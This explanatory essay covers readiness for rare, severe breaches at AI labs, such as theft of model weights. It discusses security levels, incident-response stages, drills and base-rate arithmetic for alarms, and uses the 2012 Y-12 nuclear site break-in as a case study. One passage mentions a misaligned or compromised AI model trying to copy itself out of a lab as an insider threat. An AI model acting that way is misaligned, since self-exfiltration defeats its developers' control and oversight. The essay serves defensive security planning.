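# Preparing for rare, severe security breaches at AI labs: drills, procedures fixed in advance, and missed warnings

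## What a rare, severe breach is and what readiness for it consists of

Incident response is the work of detecting, assessing, containing and recovering from a security breach, and of telling the people it affects. Large organisations get plenty of practice at it because most breaches are small and common, such as a stolen password or an infected laptop. A few kinds of breach are so rare that the staff on duty have probably never handled one, and a single case can do more damage than years of ordinary incidents. One example is the theft of a frontier AI model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) from the company that trained it.

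Good security engineering makes such a theft less likely, but readiness starts from the assumption that the engineering will one day fail. Someone then has to notice the breach, and someone needs the authority to shut down very expensive systems while there is still little evidence. Organisations prepare for this with written procedures and rehearsals, but they still often miss or discount the signs that precede a breach, partly because real breaches are so rare that nearly all alarms are false.

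### What an AI lab has to protect

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts using enormous quantities of data. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, focuses on the weights largely because running a stolen model costs far less than reproducing it. Reproducing a frontier model takes data, algorithms and computing power, and RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's structural plan, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

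Nobody can recall weights once a copy is out. A company can disable a stolen password by changing it, but a lab has no way to disable stolen weights, because the copy runs without the lab and works as well as the original for as long as anyone keeps it. The safeguards that a lab trains into a model may not last long either. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey described how his group at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the misuse of AI, removed the safety training from the openly available model Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

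Labs hold other things worth stealing. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) list several in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the labs. They also count as critical the research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, the data that goes into a model, which an attacker could poison, and the model's outputs, which an attacker could use to train an imitation. They expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from work inside the lab, as models take over AI research, and that makes an unreleased model a target well before any customer sees it. Labs also hold signing keys, the secret numbers with which a company proves that a program or a login really comes from it, and research clusters, the linked computers on which staff train and test models. An intruder in a cluster may reach the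 weights or quietly sabotage the research.

The damage is easier to repair for some of these than for others. A lab can replace a signing key or rebuild a cluster. Stolen know-how is as hard to take back as stolen weights, and it is harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey some of it. Weights are easier to protect because of their size. RAND assumed in 2024 that frontier models run to terabytes, which makes exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of an organisation's systems, easier to notice and to slow. An egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a network per unit of time, largely determines how long a thief needs. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical egress limit around the machines that hold weights, so that it still works after every other measure has failed.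 The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about such limits, which some thought extremely useful with little disruption to work and others thought ineffective and severely disruptive.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised AI model that tries to copy itself out of the lab's systems as an insider threat. Their first draft contains no measures specific to this threat, but they say the defences it would require overlap substantially with defences against states.

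### Five levels of security, and where the labs stand

RAND graded protection by the strength of the attacker that it can withstand:

- **SL1** can probably thwart amateurs, and more experienced hackers who fire off completely untargeted attacks.
- **SL2** can probably thwart most professional attackers who are acting opportunistically and with moderate effort.
- **SL3** can probably thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
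- **SL4** can probably thwart most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, the kind that those bodies can run more than a hundred times a year.
- **SL5** could plausibly thwart most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

On this scale, RAND asks for basic incident response capabilities at SL1, and for protocols and funding for rapid response at SL2, with qualified staff available at all times. From SL4 on, it also asks the lab to try to steal its own weights, by both automated and manual means. RAND's report is the best-known reference on weight security, but it deals mostly with keeping attackers out and has very little on what to do after a successful theft, because RAND left planning for the resulting harm outside its scope.

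It is hard to establish which security level the labs have reached. The most recent published level-by-level judgement appears to be Jeffrey's, from February 2024. His "informed guess" was that most labs were between SL2 and SL3, meaning they were fairly safe from opportunists, not fully safe from well-resourced criminals, and vulnerable to states. He was judging from outside, having left Anthropic's security team in 2022. He also pointed out that the situation was changing fast, since that team had grown from two part-time people to a few dozen in about two years. His guess is therefore weak evidence about the labs in late 2026.

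RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5, the top of the scale, was not yet possible. Thiergart and colleagues (March 2026) aim to give labs the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, with a further six months to switch it on. By contrast, commitments on weight security are common, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found them in 11 of the 12 safety policies that AI developers had published. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 20 experts from industry, government and research, concludes that labs face threats from states that no single company can address alone. A lab that plans sensibly therefore has to assume that a determined state could get in, and that how much it loses will then depend on how well it responds.

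### The stages of a response

The usual reference for incident response is SP 800-61, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the third revision in April 2025. The previous revision, from 2012, described a cycle with four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) explain in the third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, that they replaced this cycle because incidents had changed. In 2012 incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually clear one up in a day or two. Now they are frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months.

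The new model has six functions, three of which are ongoing work. *Govern* sets strategy and policy, *Identify* establishes what the organisation owns and what threatens it, and *Protect* puts safeguards in place. At an AI lab, this work would include a policy that names who may disconnect a training cluster, an up-to-date list of every copy of the weights, and logs that an intruder cannot erase. The other three functions make up the response itself. In *Detect*, staff find and analyse possible attacks. In *Respond*, they act on a confirmed incident, and in *Recover*, they restore what it damaged. The old final phase is now a process of continuous improvement, which draws on lessons from all six functions as soon as staff learn them.

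The last function, recovery, is a poor fit for weight theft. After a ransomware attack, recovery means restoring files and services. After a weight theft, the lab still has its files, but no backup can make them secret again. Nearly everything a response can protect therefore has to be protected earlier, through containment, which is action that stops a breach from spreading, such as cutting network access or ending a run.

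The guide's most useful passages here are therefore about authority. Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation's leadership may be the one to decide on high-impact steps such as shutting down critical services, and they want the incident policy to state which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. Where an outside provider runs some of the systems, the contract should specify what the provider may do on its own, including whether it may switch services off immediately. A lab that hasn't decided these points in advance will have to decide them during the breach.

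The guide also recommends playbooks, which are written procedures for who does what in a given type of incident. This advice suits rare breaches less well. Nelson and colleagues accept that nobody can write a detailed procedure for every situation and suggest starting with the most common types of incident, which is sensible but would make weight theft a low priority. They also recommend procedures for important processes that staff may need urgently in an emergency, such as rebuilding the main login system. An emergency cut-off for the machines that hold the weights belongs in this second category.

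In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among all measures for cost-effectiveness, but did not place playbooks among the ten most important. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs, and they disclose that several of the recommendations could enlarge its market. Their examples include standards for security testing but not playbooks.

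### What different exercises can test

An untested playbook is a guess about how people and machines will behave. Nelson and colleagues give high priority to learning from tests and exercises, and refer readers to a much older NIST publication for the details, the 2006 *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* by Grance, Nolan and colleagues. CalHospitalPrepare's *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill*, written for hospitals, describes the seven types of exercise that American emergency planners distinguish, some based on discussion and others on operations. Four of these types matter most in preparing for a rare, severe breach.

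The tabletop exercise is the cheapest of the four. JAMK's *What is a cyber exercise* reproduces a definition in which staff meet in a room, a facilitator presents a scenario and asks questions, and the participants talk through their roles, coordination and decisions. Nobody touches any equipment. Suppose the scenario is a large, unexplained flow of data out of a research cluster at two in the morning. An hour of discussion can reveal that the security team believes it is allowed to cut the connection while the head of research believes that only he is, or that the playbook names someone who has since left. It won't show whether the monitoring would have caught the flow, whether the cut-off works, or how long it takes to find the person who has to approve it. The participants also get no practice at deciding whether anything is wrong, which is usually the hardest judgement in a real breach,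 because they know from the start that something is.

*Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, describes a drill as a coordinated, supervised activity that usually validates a specific capability in a single organisation. For example, a lab might time how long its engineers need to revoke every login to the system that stores its model weights. This measures one step of the response but not the others. In a functional exercise, staff carry out their actual duties in a simulated setting, so the exercise also tests handovers between teams and can reveal delays and misunderstandings. However, the real systems may not behave as the simulation assumes.

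A full-scale exercise removes most of that gap but is correspondingly expensive. In an unannounced live drill, staff carry out the response on real or replica systems without knowing at first that it is an exercise. This is the only one of these formats that tests whether people notice and believe the signs of a breach. It is also the riskiest, because staff may shut down a real cluster unnecessarily, which costs as much in a drill as in a false alarm. Staff who have been through a few live drills may also mistake the next real intrusion for another drill. A red team, people or tools used to attack the organisation to test its defences, can supply the realistic intrusion that such a drill needs. Evidence is needed to establish whether any of these exercises improves the response to a real breach.

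### Why most alarms are false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied a well-known puzzle about medical tests to computer security. Put in terms of breaches, the puzzle is how likely an alert is to be real if 1 in 10,000 of the events a detector examines belongs to a real breach (the base rate), and the detector flags 99% of those events and 1% of the rest.

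Most people guess far too high. Take a million events. A hundred are real, and the detector flags 99 of them. The other 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 1% of those as well, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Of 10,098 alerts, 99 are real, or just under 1%. As a formula, from Bayes' theorem:

P(real | alert) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

The harmless events swamp the real ones simply because there are so many more of them. It follows that a detector which catches more real breaches barely helps, while one which raises fewer false alarms helps enormously. With the base rate still at 1 in 10,000, the same formula gives:

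| Share of real events caught | Share of harmless events flagged | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 70% | 0.01% | 41% |

In Axelsson's example, a small office network produced a million log records and suffered two attempted intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in about ten records. For two thirds of its alerts to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag no more than 1 record in 100,000. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alerts would be real, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

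If a second detector of the same quality, using different evidence, also flags the event, the chance that it is real rises from 1% to about 50%. This increase depends on the detectors being independent, because a second flag adds no information if both detectors are reacting to the same overnight backup job.

By the same arithmetic, an event that the first detector passes as harmless has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being real. But that figure assumes the detector catches 99% of real attacks, and one that does so against ordinary criminals may do much worse against a state. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intruders go undiscovered for years.

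### When to stop anyway

It is tempting to conclude that an alert with a 1% chance of being real deserves little attention. Whether it does depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the breach is real, C the cost of a needless stop, and L the loss if a real breach runs on. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × L. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, if a stop that interrupts a real breach counts as free, since the lab would have to stop then in any case. Stopping is the better choice when

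p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L).

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a needless stop costs $1 million and a completed theft costs $10 billion. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance that an alert is real exceeds a threshold of about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. An alert with a 1% chance of being real is at nearly a hundred times that threshold. Carrying on has an expected cost of about $98 million, and stopping has one of about $1 million. The lab should therefore stop, even though 99 of every 100 such stops will be needless.

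Stopping for every such alert looks less strange over a year. If the lab examines 10,000 events that remain after some automatic filtering, and one is real, it will see about 100 alerts, or two a week. Stopping for all of them costs roughly $100 million and very probably averts a loss of $10 billion. The decision doesn't depend much on the exact size of L, which nobody knows. For an alert with a 1% chance of being real, stopping is worthwhile as long as the loss is more than about 100 times the cost of a stop. If C is $1 million, people should stop whether they estimate the damage from a weight theft at $1 billion or $100 billion.

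The result is more sensitive to C. If a stop means abandoning a long training run and costs $100 million, a 1% alert no longer justifies it, even against a loss of $10 billion. The formula also assumes that a stop prevents the whole loss, so speed matters. If most of the weights have already left the lab and stopping would avert only 1% of the damage, the threshold rises to about 1% and a single alert no longer justifies a stop.

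A more serious weakness is that the rule treats each alert as a separate decision that staff will carry out. Staff who have stopped work a hundred times for nothing may no longer comply. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but from studies of control rooms in power stations and similar plants, he judged that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its alerts were false. Here, 99 in 100 are false. If fatigue halves the chance that staff act in a real breach, the expected loss grows by $5 billion, fifty times the yearly cost of needless stops. A lab that simply orders its staff to be more resolute ignores this loss, which is the largest in the calculation.

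Waiting for a second signal before acting on an alert is one way to reduce needless stops. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research paper, derives the best waiting time, and in its simulations a simplified version of that policy did better than rules often used in practice. Waiting is probably good advice for many intrusions. When the target is model weights, however, the risk grows the longer the lab waits, because data may be leaving the whole time and can't be recovered.

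The remaining options are better detectors and cheaper stops, and cheaper stops are often easier to achieve. The first step can be to throttle outbound traffic from one cluster for an hour, rather than halt the company, while a second person looks at the evidence. If that costs $10,000 instead of $1 million, the threshold falls to one in a million, and few people will resent the interruption. A lab can also work out these costs before any incident and record the answer as a pre-committed procedure, a rule that ties a stated trigger to a stated action and a named decision-maker. The engineer on the night shift then doesn't have to weigh a certain, visible cost against a very improbable catastrophe alone, while a manager's expensive experiment is running on the affected machines.

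## Alarms that were discounted: the 2012 break-in at the Y-12 nuclear site

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which the US Department of Energy (DOE) owns, stores and processes uranium for American nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 financial year, and Gregory Friedman, the DOE's Inspector General, called it "the Fort Knox of the Department". The guards had a procedure fixed in advance for when a fence sensor raised an alarm, which required someone to check the spot in person or through a fixed-view camera. Yet in the early hours of 28 July 2012, three peace activists with bolt cutters reached the wall of the main uranium store before any guard noticed them.

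### The night of the break-in

The activists were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, Michael Walli, 63, and Greg Boertje-Obed, a 57-year-old house painter. Huotari (2012) reported for a local news site, in *Y-12 cameras weren’t working, guards failed to react, federal letter says*, that they came over a ridge on the north side of the plant. Accounts differ on whether they crossed three chain-link fences or four. *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), the transcript of a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing held six weeks after the break-in, resolves the discrepancy. Daniel Poneman, the deputy energy secretary, explained that a boundary fence without sensors runs along the ridge, and that three more fences, with sensors between them, surround the protected area.

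The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) established that the guard force knew immediately that several alarms had gone off at the uranium store, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. Instead, an officer at a post inside the building, beside the point of entry, turned a movable camera towards the fences. The camera showed two of the activists, already through the first of the three inner fences and cutting the next one, but the officer missed them. The rules forbade using a movable camera to check an alarm, partly because an intruder can watch where it points and keep out of its view, but officials in the guard force believed it was acceptable. A second officer silenced a local alarm without looking out of the gun port or the window.

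The activists painted slogans on the wall, splashed it with human blood and beat on the concrete with a hammer. Officers took them for maintenance workers, and told the Inspector General's staff that work crews often turned up in the dark without warning. The plant's shift office confirmed that crews worked early in the morning, but said the guard force was involved in the approval process. The investigators couldn't reconcile the two accounts.

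The first guard to arrive stayed in his vehicle briefly to take a phone call from a supervisor. He said he noticed the activists only when they walked up to him and surrendered. He then got out, but he didn't draw his weapon or secure the area, and he let them wander and take things out of their backpacks. When a supervisor arrived and asked him to keep watch while the supervisor put on protective gear, the guard kept looking away towards other parts of the site.

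That guard lost his job within two weeks. *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), described him as the one guard who had done his job, because he apprehended the activists. The Inspector General's description of his conduct is hard to reconcile with that. But POGO was right about the order of events, because the activists had cut all three inner fences and reached the wall before he arrived. A flawless response from him would have mattered a great deal against attackers with explosives, but it wouldn't have kept anyone away from the building.

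The guards' response time is secret. Walli said the three were on the site for at least two hours, though much of that was probably the walk from the ridge. Poneman told the committee that guards should have arrived within a minute or two once several sensors went off in succession. His reasoning is the same as in the base-rate calculation with two detectors. A squirrel could easily set off one alarm, but it is much less likely to set off a series that moves inwards from fence to fence. Such a series was the most informative signal the system could produce, but Huotari reported that the federal contracting officer, in a letter to the plant's operator, had called the plans for responding to multiple alarms inadequate.

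### Why an alarm meant so little

Friedman told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that guards had faced "a huge number of false alarms" from squirrels and other animals, and had become somewhat numb to them. Nobody seems to have published a count for the night of the break-in. At a second hearing, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Security* (2013), Representative Jim Cooper of Tennessee spoke of hundreds of false alarms a day but gave no source.

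The best figures come from a later audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015). Y-12 had recently installed a new alarm system, Argus, but had connected it to the site's old sensors and wiring to save money. Argus was more sensitive than its predecessor, and false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25% when it went into use. (A nuisance alarm has a real but harmless cause, such as an animal, while a false alarm usually means one with no apparent cause.) From May 2012 to July 2014, false and nuisance alarms together averaged more than 35% of the alarms operators handled each month.

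Although the 35% rate is far below the 99% in the base-rate example, the other alarms weren't caused by intruders either, since Congress would have heard about any other intrusions. Most presumably came from authorised work and tests. The 35% average also covers two years in which Y-12 was trying to lower the rate because of the break-in, so it probably understates the rate the guards were used to in July 2012.

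As early as June 2011, before Argus went live, users complained about its cluttered maps and unfamiliar location labels, which slowed operators down. By October, they had listed almost 200 problems, 36 of them critical to how the system worked. The project manager postponed dealing with them until after the changeover, and security officials were asked to stop raising them at the daily project meetings.

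An operator who doubts an alarm can easily check it if there is a working camera. The fixed camera covering the point of entry had been out of service for about six months. Schneier's *Human and Technology Failures in Nuclear Facilities* quotes an article saying that a fifth of the site's cameras weren't working that night. Y-12 had rated cameras as "security significant", one step below "critical", which allowed repairs to wait. The Pantex weapons plant in Texas rated its cameras critical, and DOE required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours. After the break-in, Y-12 repaired its cameras within days. Glenn Podonsky, DOE's head of security oversight, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that his inspectors had looked into two of them, and that one had taken 24 hours to repair while the other had only needed a circuit breaker flipped.

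Another security feature, which the DOE Office of Inspector General did not name, would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone, but it was also broken. Nobody knew how long it had been broken, because the people who tested the equipment only checked that it sent a signal.

For each broken device the site had a "compensatory measure", which usually meant sending an officer to look. Officers had to drive across the site to check what they could otherwise have seen on a screen, while the new system was producing more alarms and the guard contractor, told to plan for a smaller budget, had cut back its patrols. Guards also started their shifts without a list of broken equipment and often discovered a fault only when they tried to use a device.

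Contractor and federal officials received a daily report of degraded equipment, but none of them assessed the combined effect of the outages on any part of the site. Federal officials told the DOE Office of Inspector General that, under the department's system of contractor self-governance, they could not intervene as long as a compensatory measure was in place. One organisation ran the sensors and cameras while another, under a separate contract, ran the guards, so the guards who dealt with the false alarms had no control over the equipment that caused them.

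### Tests whose answers the guards had seen

Y-12 did test its defences, and the results were good. Its problems with the tests themselves went back a long way.

On 26 June 2003 the guard force defended the site in four mock attacks. Live exercises cost $50,000 to $85,000 each, so the site ran computer simulations first and used the exercises to check them. The simulations predicted that the defenders would decisively lose two of the attacks. When they won all four, the federal site manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the defenders had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions. The investigators concluded that the results were unreliable.

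The investigators also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described similar conduct at Oak Ridge since the mid-1980s. They said managers had told defenders which building and wall the attackers would target, swapped in the best-prepared guards, and kept six or seven extra guards armed and waiting. They also said guards had tampered with the laser gear that registers simulated hits by removing the batteries or smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline. The investigators found this testimony credible but had no documents to support it, and the two employees whom witnesses named denied it. It is documented, however, that the guard contractor helped plan the tests it took part in and that its fee depended on an evaluation of its performance.

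The second case came a month after the break-in, while Congress and the press were watching. The department's security inspectors had come to Y-12 to examine the guard force. At about 11 pm on 29 August, one of them found a copy of the next day's written test in the patrol vehicle of the officer escorting him. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced how it got there. The inspectors had emailed the test to the plant's operator and the federal site office to check its accuracy. The operator passed it to a manager at the guard contractor, who passed it to two officers. One of them mentioned it at a daily planning meeting and sent it, with the answers, to the shift captains as a study aid, and it went down the ranks from there.

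Everyone involved denied any intent to cheat. The Inspector General had no direct evidence against them but found the denials hard to believe because the document was clearly labeled as a test. One email sent with it warned that it "would not be a good idea" for an officer to have the questions in hand during an audit. The sender said he had meant only that the material was restricted to guards. The inspectors rewrote the test.

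A compromised test does more harm than no test, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose managers think there is a 50% chance that their guard force is ready for an attack. An honest test, with figures invented for illustration, passes a ready force 90% of the time and an unready one 20% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the force is ready is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%.

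Now suppose the defenders have seen the answers, so that an unready force also passes 90% of the time. A pass carries no information, and the chance that the force is ready is still 50%. Managers who don't know about the leak will still believe it is 82%. They will be more willing to delay a camera repair or cut a patrol, and less likely to believe anyone who tells them that the guards have stopped responding to alarms.

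An honest test can also mislead if it covers only part of a security system. In May 2012, two months before the break-in, a departmental assessment concluded that Y-12's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. The DOE Office of Inspector General pointed out that the assessment covered only the alarm system. Its conclusion was correct, since the alarms did detect the activists, but nobody had measured whether a guard would go and look.

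There is no evidence that the 2003 exercise contributed to the failure nine years later, and budget pressure is enough to explain the cut in patrols. There is evidence, though, that good ratings at these sites deserved little trust. Federal managers' high marks for Y-12 rested largely on the contractor's assessments of itself. According to the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's oversight panel, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and its federal overseers had both given the laboratory's physical security passing marks before independent inspectors tested it in 2008. The inspectors found that the guard force deserved the lowest possible rating.

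### People miss what they rarely find

The officer with the movable camera had the intruders on his screen but did not notice them. Laziness is one explanation, and the article Schneier quotes describes a guard chatting instead of watching a working camera. But attentive people also make this mistake, and psychologists can reliably produce it in experiments.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered, overlapping images, a task meant to resemble baggage screening. They varied only how often a tool was present. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This increase in misses as targets become rarer is called the low-prevalence effect.

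Haste may be part of the reason people miss more targets when targets are rare. People who say "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row start to press the key before they have finished looking. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people take back their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. However, in further experiments published the same year, Wolfe and colleagues found that the effect survived several attempts to remove it. They concluded that searchers could still tell targets from clutter as well as before, but required more evidence before saying a target was there.

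That shift makes sense if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, but not if a miss does thousands of times more. Telling people about the stakes does not seem to be enough to undo the shift.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't See It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

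Airports have a partial remedy called threat image projection. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the machine displays a message that the threat was artificial. If not, it records a miss and notifies the screener. This makes targets less rare, gives screeners immediate feedback and tracks how many inserted threats each one catches.

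Its effect on real threats is hard to measure, because nobody knows how many real weapons get through. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013) provides the closest good evidence. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 new US airport screeners on simulated bags. The screeners first worked through three blocks in which at most 5% of bags held a threat, with no feedback. They then did a block in which half the bags held a threat, with full feedback, followed by another block in which threats were rare. They found a larger share of the threats in the common block than in the rare ones, and did better in the last rare block than in the first three. So the benefit of a burst of practice carries over, at least within a test session. Airports can't put fake bombs in half of all bags, and the test doesn't show how long the benefit would last on the job.

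Another advantage of the method for a site like Y-12 is that nobody can leak the answers to a test that arrives at random during ordinary work. A security team at an AI lab could do much the same by mixing fake traces of a large data transfer into its real alerts and recording how many the analysts escalate, and how fast. The fakes would have to look real, because analysts who learn to recognise them will score well without getting better at catching real threats.

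### What false alarms do to the people who answer them

Alarm fatigue is the growing reluctance to respond to an alarm after many earlier ones came to nothing. It often occurs together with the low-prevalence effect but is a different problem. The second Y-12 officer silenced the alarm without looking out, so his error was not a failure to spot something on a screen.

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), students worked on a demanding task while alarms interrupted them. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were true from 25% to 75%. About nine in ten participants answered alarms roughly in proportion to that share, so if a quarter were true, they answered about a quarter. This is a poor strategy, because if the stakes justify answering one alarm, they justify answering every other alarm that looks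 like it. If people behave the same way at much lower rates, which the experiment didn't test, guards whose alarms are true once in several thousand times will answer almost none.

Computer security teams work under similar conditions. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for intrusions. The practitioners described very high rates of false alarms that someone has to check by hand. Most were what the researchers call benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detected the activity it was built to detect, but a colleague had a legitimate reason for it. The alarms set off by squirrels at Y-12 belong in the same category. A better sensor won't remove such alarms, because the sensor is already working correctly. Removing them requires information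 about what is normal, such as a schedule of which work crew is due at which wall.

Interviews can't show whether false alarms make analysts miss real attacks, and experimental evidence gives the idea of fatigue only mixed support. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance*, Layman and Roden (2023) had two groups sort simulated alerts into true and false. In one group's set, 50% of the alerts were false; in the other's, 86% were. The second group's median time was 40% longer, and the share of its "true" verdicts that were correct was 47% lower. Some of that drop is a base-rate effect, since fewer of the second group's alerts were real. But the two groups caught about the same share of the real attacks.

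This result doesn't carry over to the guards at Y-12. Participants in an experiment know that somebody will mark their answers, and they finish before they get bored. The guards had dealt with false alarms from animals at the same fences for months. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about claiming that false alarms alone make people miss real ones. False alarms seem more likely to do so over a long period, when each check is laborious and nobody notices if it is skipped.

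### When nothing happens, night after night

A broken camera gets fixed after it leads to a break-in, but if nothing happens for six months, the camera begins to look unnecessary. Dillon and Tinsley studied this kind of inference in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not. In one study, participants judged the manager of a fictional space mission, who made the same decisions in every version of the story. They rated the manager about as highly when the mission escaped disaster by luck as when it simply succeeded, and much lower when it failed.

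Another study asked participants whether to drive a Mars rover on when the forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, which would bring a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure. A later article, *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011), reports that 13% of those who knew nothing about the rover's past chose to drive on, compared with three quarters of those who had learned that it had come through earlier storms unharmed. Both groups accepted the 40% figure, but the lucky history made the second group more comfortable with the risk.

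The participants said they had not revised the 40%, which supports calling this a bias. Revising it would have been reasonable, because a rover that has survived several storms may well be tougher than its designers thought. The quiet months at Y-12 were even weaker evidence of safety, because a broken camera does harm only when somebody tries to break in, which hardly ever happens.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a whole organisation can gradually come to discount warnings in this way. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the space shuttle that broke up in January 1986 with seven people aboard, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. Hot gas had damaged such seals on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any such damage. Each time, engineers at NASA and the booster's manufacturer analysed the damage, concluded that it was within a safety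 margin and recorded it as an acceptable risk in a formal review. As flights kept returning safely, they came to expect the damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Her most important claim is that the engineers were following the rules, and had not hidden anything or knowingly gambled with lives.

The cameras at Y-12 fit her description quite well. A fault appeared, an approved temporary measure covered it, managers listed it every day, and nothing happened. One federal official told the DOE Office of Inspector General that equipment might never be repaired because of cost and risk considerations, making the temporary measure permanent. The movable camera fits too, since guard force officials thought its use was within the rules.

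Other parts of the story don't fit Vaughan's account well. The engineers she studied examined the damage closely and reasoned to the wrong conclusion, whereas nobody at Y-12 had analysed the combined effect of the outages. The officer who silenced an alarm without checking its cause was not applying a standard that a review had relaxed. Security at the site also improved and then worsened again, rather than declining steadily. Podonsky told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that his inspectors had found serious problems at Y-12 in 2008, that the site had corrected them in 2009, and that the corrections had deteriorated over the next two years. Friedman described the same cycle to the House Armed Services Committee, saying that the effort evaporates after a short-term fix. That committee's chairman listed reviews from 1999, 2002 and 2005 that had found much the same faults in the department's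 security.

This kind of neglect needs a different remedy from the problem Vaughan described. Engineers who have talked themselves into accepting a risk need an outsider to challenge their reasoning. At Y-12 there was often no such reasoning to challenge, and the site lacked anyone who would come back a year later to check that the cameras still worked.

### How clear were the signs at the time?

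Anyone who knows how the night ended will find the guards' behaviour baffling. Roberta Wohlstetter warned against this reaction in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her study of why Japan's attack of December 1941 surprised the United States. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear", she wrote. She argued that American officials had plenty of evidence before the attack, but that it was mixed with a mass of other evidence that pointed elsewhere.

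Two events on the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack closely resemble Y-12. About an hour before the first bombs fell, an American destroyer reported that it had attacked a submarine near the harbour entrance. The admiral in command waited for confirmation because he had already received so many false reports of submarines. Then radar operators picked up a large group of aircraft, and the duty officer took them for American bombers due from the mainland. He had a plausible innocent explanation, as the guards at Y-12 did when they assumed maintenance crews were at work.

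Experiments support Wohlstetter's warning. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each outcome had been. Those who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34%. Those who were told that the British had won put it at about 57%, even though he had asked them to judge from the description alone.

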